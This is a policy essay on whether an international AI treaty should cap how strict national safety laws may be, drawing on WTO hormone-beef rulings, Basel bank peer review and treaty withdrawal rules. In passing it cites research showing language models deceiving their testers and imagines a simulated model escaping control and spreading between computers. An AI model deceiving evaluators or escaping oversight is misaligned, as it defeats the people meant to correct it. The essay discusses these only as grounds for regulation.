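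A national law should stop applying only when the duty replacing it binds companies in that country. Under a treaty that could take a long time, because each party has to pass its own implementing law. If a ceiling on national rules began when the treaty entered into force, a strict state could have to repeal its rules years before other parties had adopted any.

Other parts of the US and EU experience don't carry over to a treaty. When Congress or the EU overrides a state's law, it can put a regulator with staff and money in its place. The June draft offered the federal AI centre $100 million a year, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. A treaty would have no such regulator unless the parties created one. If the treaty's ceiling covered a subject on which the treaty imposed no duty, neither a national parliament nor any central body could impose one.

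Unlike Texas, however, a party to a treaty can usually withdraw after giving notice, and it can keep applying its strict law in breach of the treaty if its own courts don't enforce the treaty. A treaty ceiling might therefore remove less protection in practice than its text suggests, though a treaty is badly drafted if a government has to break it to protect its people.

A state also loses less from a ceiling where its own law could do little anyway, as with a model that escapes from a laboratory abroad. A small country might reasonably give up its right to set stricter testing rules in exchange for a strict common test. It has no such reason to give up its rules on chatbots for children, and a treaty on frontier AI does not need to require that.

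## Who decides whether a national law is stricter?

A 24-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 72-hour one, but most laws differ from a treaty on several points, and a law can be stricter on one and laxer on another. Someone then has to decide whether the law complies, and a ceiling creates many more of these decisions than a floor does. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has long ruled on strict food safety laws, and the Basel Committee has long graded national banking rules. Neither has been able to make a large economy change a law that it was determined to keep.

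### Two laws that nobody can rank

Suppose a treaty requires developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that kills or seriously injures someone or causes more than $100 million in damage. State A wants fast reports of the worst accidents, and state B wants reports of all incidents. Suppose also that developers have 100 incidents in a year. Eight cause death or serious injury, twelve cause more than $100 million in damage but no death or serious injury, and eighty are near misses.

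| | Treaty | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Incidents covered | Death, serious injury or large damage | Death or serious injury | All of these and near misses |
| Reports in the year | 20 | 8 | 100 |

A's regulator can step in quickly after a model kills someone, but it never hears about the other 92 incidents. B's regulator hears about the near misses and can learn from them, but it may read about a spreading accident six days too late. Which law protects people better depends on whether the next disaster develops over hours or months, which nobody knows.

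A judge who compared the laws with the treaty point by point would find that A falls short on the definition and B on the deadline. If the judge weighed each law as a whole, either might pass, depending on what the judge thought about AI accidents. The point-by-point method seems better for a treaty because legislators can predict the outcome. They would know that A has to add the twelve damage cases and B has to shorten its deadline. American courts would also need to choose a method if Congress passed Trahan's revised bill, which would keep only the more protective state laws.

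Under maximum harmonization, each law would breach the treaty twice, because A's definition is too narrow and its deadline too short, while B's definition is too wide and its deadline too long.

### When a dispute can start

Under minimum harmonization, someone has to judge a national law only when the state seems to fall short of the treaty. If a state carries out every duty in the treaty and then adds more, nobody has to decide how much stricter its law is. Under maximum harmonization, each added rule raises the question of whether the treaty covers that subject and, if so, whether the rule goes beyond it. If twenty parties each add three rules a year, there are sixty possible disputes a year under maximum harmonization, while the same rules would create none under minimum harmonization.

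If enforcement depends on complaints, states will probably enforce a ceiling more vigorously than a floor. A rule that is too strict costs a developer money, and the developer can ask its government to object, whereas the people in other countries who are endangered by a rule that is too weak may not know that it exists.

The European Commission can sue a state without waiting for a complaint. Most treaties have no body with that power, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves disputes to negotiation.

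### Beef, hormones and the WTO

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, is the best-known attempt to let states exceed an international standard only for good reasons. Under Article 3.2, a national rule that conforms to the standard is presumed lawful. Article 3.3 allows more protection "if there is a scientific justification", meaning that the state has examined the available science and found the standard insufficient for the level of protection it has chosen. Under Article 5, the state must base its rule on a risk assessment and may not restrict trade more than that level of protection requires.

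The EU barred its farmers from giving cattle six growth hormones and banned imports of meat from treated animals. International standards existed for five of the hormones. The United States and Canada, which export beef from treated cattle, challenged the import ban. A WTO panel agreed with them, and the EU appealed.

The EU itself argued that its ban gave more protection than the standards, so no judge had to decide which rule was stricter. The dispute was about whether the EU could justify that protection. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that states have an "autonomous right" to choose a higher level of protection, so the complaining state must first make a case against the rule. But it also held that a risk assessment must reasonably support the rule, and the EU's evidence did not adequately support its ban.

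The studies of hormone residues in meat had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good practice. Other studies, including some by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but did not cover residues in meat. One expert, Dr. Lucier, estimated that of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating treated meat. The judges calculated that this risk could affect up to 371 people in the EU. They gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied the residues himself.

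The panel had also found that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, citing deep public anxiety about hormones and scandals over black-market veterinary drugs. The EU still lost, even though the judges did not think it was protecting its farmers. Under an AI treaty with a similar test, a tribunal could strike down a strict law that a government had passed entirely for safety.

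The EU kept the ban and missed its May 1999 deadline to comply, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a case summary by the US trade representative's office. Arbitrators put the harm to American exports at $116.8 million a year, and in July the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate by that amount, which it did by imposing 100% duties on a list of European products. Canada could also retaliate, by up to 11.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

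In 2003 the EU amended the ban and said it now complied. The United States disagreed and kept its duties. A second panel found fault with both sides, but in 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the new ban and the continued sanctions, as The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008) reports. The ban's legality was still unresolved after ten years of litigation.

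The two governments settled in May 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, starting at 20,000 tons a year and rising to 45,000 from the fourth year (USTR 2009). The United States shortened its list of punitive duties. In 2019 the EU reserved 35,000 tonnes of the quota for American beef, according to Agriland. Neither agreement required the EU to accept meat from treated cattle.

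In practice, then, the WTO's limit let the EU keep its strict rules if it accepted trade retaliation, which it could afford. A smaller economy might have given in. Retaliation could also be much larger for AI, because arbitrators base it on lost exports. If a safety law kept out a developer that would have earned $2 billion a year in that country, the developer's government might claim retaliation on that scale.

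The WTO's final court, the Appellate Body, stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A state that loses before a panel can now often stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. An AI treaty that relied on a standing court would have the same weakness if one government could veto appointments.

### Scientific justification for accidents that have not happened

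Suppose an AI treaty barred parties from setting reporting deadlines shorter than 72 hours, with an exception copied from Article 3.3. A party that wanted a 24-hour deadline would have to give a scientific justification, even though the worst accidents it feared had not happened yet.

Much of the 1998 ruling would help that party. The Appellate Body did not require a minimum size of risk or laboratory proof. It said that a risk assessment should consider danger "in the real world where people live and work and die", and that the panel was wrong to treat evidence about the abuse of hormones as irrelevant. For AI, this would let a government count misuse by criminals as well as faults in the model. A state may also rely on an assessment by another state or an international organization, so it wouldn't need its own testing laboratory. It may even follow a minority of qualified scientists, especially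 if the risk is life-threatening, which matters for AI because experts disagree so much about it.

Other parts of the ruling would hurt a government defending a stricter AI law. The judges said that purely theoretical uncertainty isn't enough to justify a stricter law, because science can never prove that something is completely safe. A government therefore couldn't just argue that nobody has proved a model harmless. It would also need evidence about the specific danger. A paper showing that language models sometimes deceive their testers might be insufficient for the same reason as the general cancer studies, because it wouldn't show how the models covered by the law could cause the accidents the law is meant to prevent.

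The hardest part would be showing that the danger justifies the deadline. Strong evidence that a model could escape its developer's control doesn't show that regulators need to know within 24 hours. The government could run an exercise in which a simulated model spreads between computers, and compare how much of the spread officials can still stop after one day and after three. That would be useful evidence, but the other side could reasonably say that the result depended on the simulation's design.

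Article 5.7 of the food agreement looks more suitable. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a state may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU had not invoked this article in the first case, but it did so in 2003 for five of the six hormones.

But the state must still provide evidence that there isn't enough evidence, as Vecchione points out in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient*. Vecchione argues that the WTO's view of science had prevented any use of the precautionary principle, and thinks the 2008 ruling began to address this. The ruling accepted that evidence that once seemed sufficient can become insufficient when new findings cast doubt on it, and that an international standard doesn't prevent a state that wants more protection from relying on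 Article 5.7. Both points would matter for AI, where last year's safety tests may be weak evidence about this year's models.

The 2008 ruling also limited what judges should decide. In the EU's account, reported by the WTO (2008), a panel should assess whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the state's assessment, rather than choose the best science. The EU also said that panels should not appoint experts whose impartiality is in doubt, such as scientists who had worked on the standard under challenge. Impartial experts would be hard to find for frontier AI, because many of the people who understand the models work or have worked for developers.

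A panel could probably apply no more than a modest test of this sort to AI risks. A competent government could nearly always pass it, which is a drawback for supporters of a ceiling. If drafters make the exception easy enough to use for dangers nobody has seen yet, the ceiling will stop only careless or dishonest laws.

### How bank regulators grade one another

The Basel Committee has no court, and its standards for banks are not legally binding. Since 2012 its members have instead reviewed one another's rules. The committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists reviews for 28 jurisdictions, which hold 90% of the world's banking assets.

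The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure, which takes about a year. The jurisdiction first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the Basel text line by line, and a second expert checks each list of differences. The experts ignore differences in wording that lead to the same result. They estimate how the remaining differences affect financial stability and fair competition between countries, using data from a sample of banks where they can. The team proposes one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant (until 2025, "materially non-compliant") or non-compliant. The whole committee approves the report by consensus. The jurisdiction under review can comment but has no part in the decision.

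Stricter national rules count as compliant. The experts list them without evaluating them further, and may not use them to offset weaker rules elsewhere. If the experts applied this method to the two reporting laws, they would record one shortfall for A and one for B, then assess how much each one matters. A's fast reports would not offset the twelve incidents its regulator never hears about.

American banking rules have shown the same mixture. American Banker's *US Mostly Complying with Basel Regime* describes the 2014 review of 13 components. The United States was compliant on seven, largely compliant on four, and materially non-compliant on two, securitization and market risk. Its overall grade was "largely compliant", and in several areas its rules were stricter than Basel's.

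The EU did worse that month. Its overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the lowest the committee had given any member up to then, according to Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards*. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* found eight of 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. One of the two failures came mainly from how the EU treated banks' exposures to companies, small businesses and governments. More recent grades have been milder. In December 2025 the United Kingdom received "largely compliant" grades on two standards, one for stable funding and one for large exposures to a single borrower, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes assessment reports on the implementation of its global standards* (2025).

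American banks object to the rule against offsetting. Basel lets a bank's own risk models reduce its capital requirement to no less than 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, expected US regulators to require the full 100% and complained that reviewers could still fail the United States over technical differences. It argued that reviewers should judge the overall strength of a country's banks instead.

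That argument has some force for banks, because extra capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. It is much weaker for AI safety rules. Reporting one accident faster doesn't help with another that no developer had to report, and a strict audit doesn't make up for poor protection against theft. So an AI treaty has more reason than Basel does to compare laws point by point.

Peer review seems to change some rules. Regulators often want a better grade, so the handbook sets a cut-off date for last-minute corrections and sometimes extends it by up to three months. But nothing happens to a member that accepts a bad grade. The EU, for example, kept its lighter capital requirement for loans to small businesses in its later banking laws.

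The reviews are also slow. The Basel Committee adopted a set of capital rules between 2017 and 2020, and its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) lists publication dates for the reports on them from late 2026 to the middle of 2030. Frontier AI rules might be obsolete long before such reviews were finished. The reviewers also assess the text of the rules but not their enforcement, where governments seem most likely to undercut one another. An AI treaty would need faster reviews that also covered inspections and fines.

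With those changes, peer review could work reasonably well for a treaty floor. It would work badly for a ceiling, because the experts would have to evaluate every stricter rule that they now only list.

### What a state can do about a ceiling it thinks unsafe

Suppose the 72-hour ceiling is in force and a government becomes convinced it needs reports within 24 hours. If it can't use an exception, it can break the treaty, try to amend it, or withdraw.

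The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef in breach of WTO rules, though it faced authorized retaliation. Under an AI treaty without a court or authorized retaliation, a state that broke the ceiling might suffer little more than a loss of reputation. But if a state can ignore the ceiling without serious consequences because it considers the rule unsafe, the same freedom would let others ignore the floor if they considered it useless. Amending the treaty avoids this problem, but may come too late if every party has to agree.

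Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out the general rules on withdrawal from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may lawfully withdraw from a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state may leave only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it. A government worried about more capable models would find this hard to argue, since the parties would have written the treaty because they expected such models.

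In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers a different kind of agreement, a cap on the computation that developers may use for training. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out when the parties could safely relax the cap. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke based that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, out of concern that a country outside the agreement could build one and catch up while the members were still bound. If no such country existed, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

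The precedents are part of the reason. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on extraordinary events. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still don't accept that it has left. Finke also argues that governments change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and that a state that has no acceptable way to leave is more likely to break the agreement.

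The case for allowing a state to leave is stronger when the treaty sets a ceiling on safety rules. In Finke's scenario, a state leaves to build more powerful AI, which endangers everyone. A state that leaves because of a ceiling wants to regulate more strictly, which gives other countries much less to fear. The case for letting it leave therefore doesn't depend on whether some other country has stayed outside the treaty.

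Full withdrawal is still a clumsy remedy. A government that left to get its 24-hour deadline would also free itself from the 72-hour floor, and a later government could then abolish reporting altogether. The other parties would no longer owe it anything under the treaty, including warnings about accidents abroad. The government would also have to wait out Finke's four-month notice period, which may be too long if the danger is immediate.

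Under the Vienna Convention, a state can normally withdraw only from a whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Drafters who include a ceiling on how strict national laws can be could therefore let a party suspend that provision alone. The party would have to give public reasons, and the suspension would take effect immediately and have a fixed date for review. The party would remain bound by the rest of the treaty, and its developers would have to report within 24 hours.
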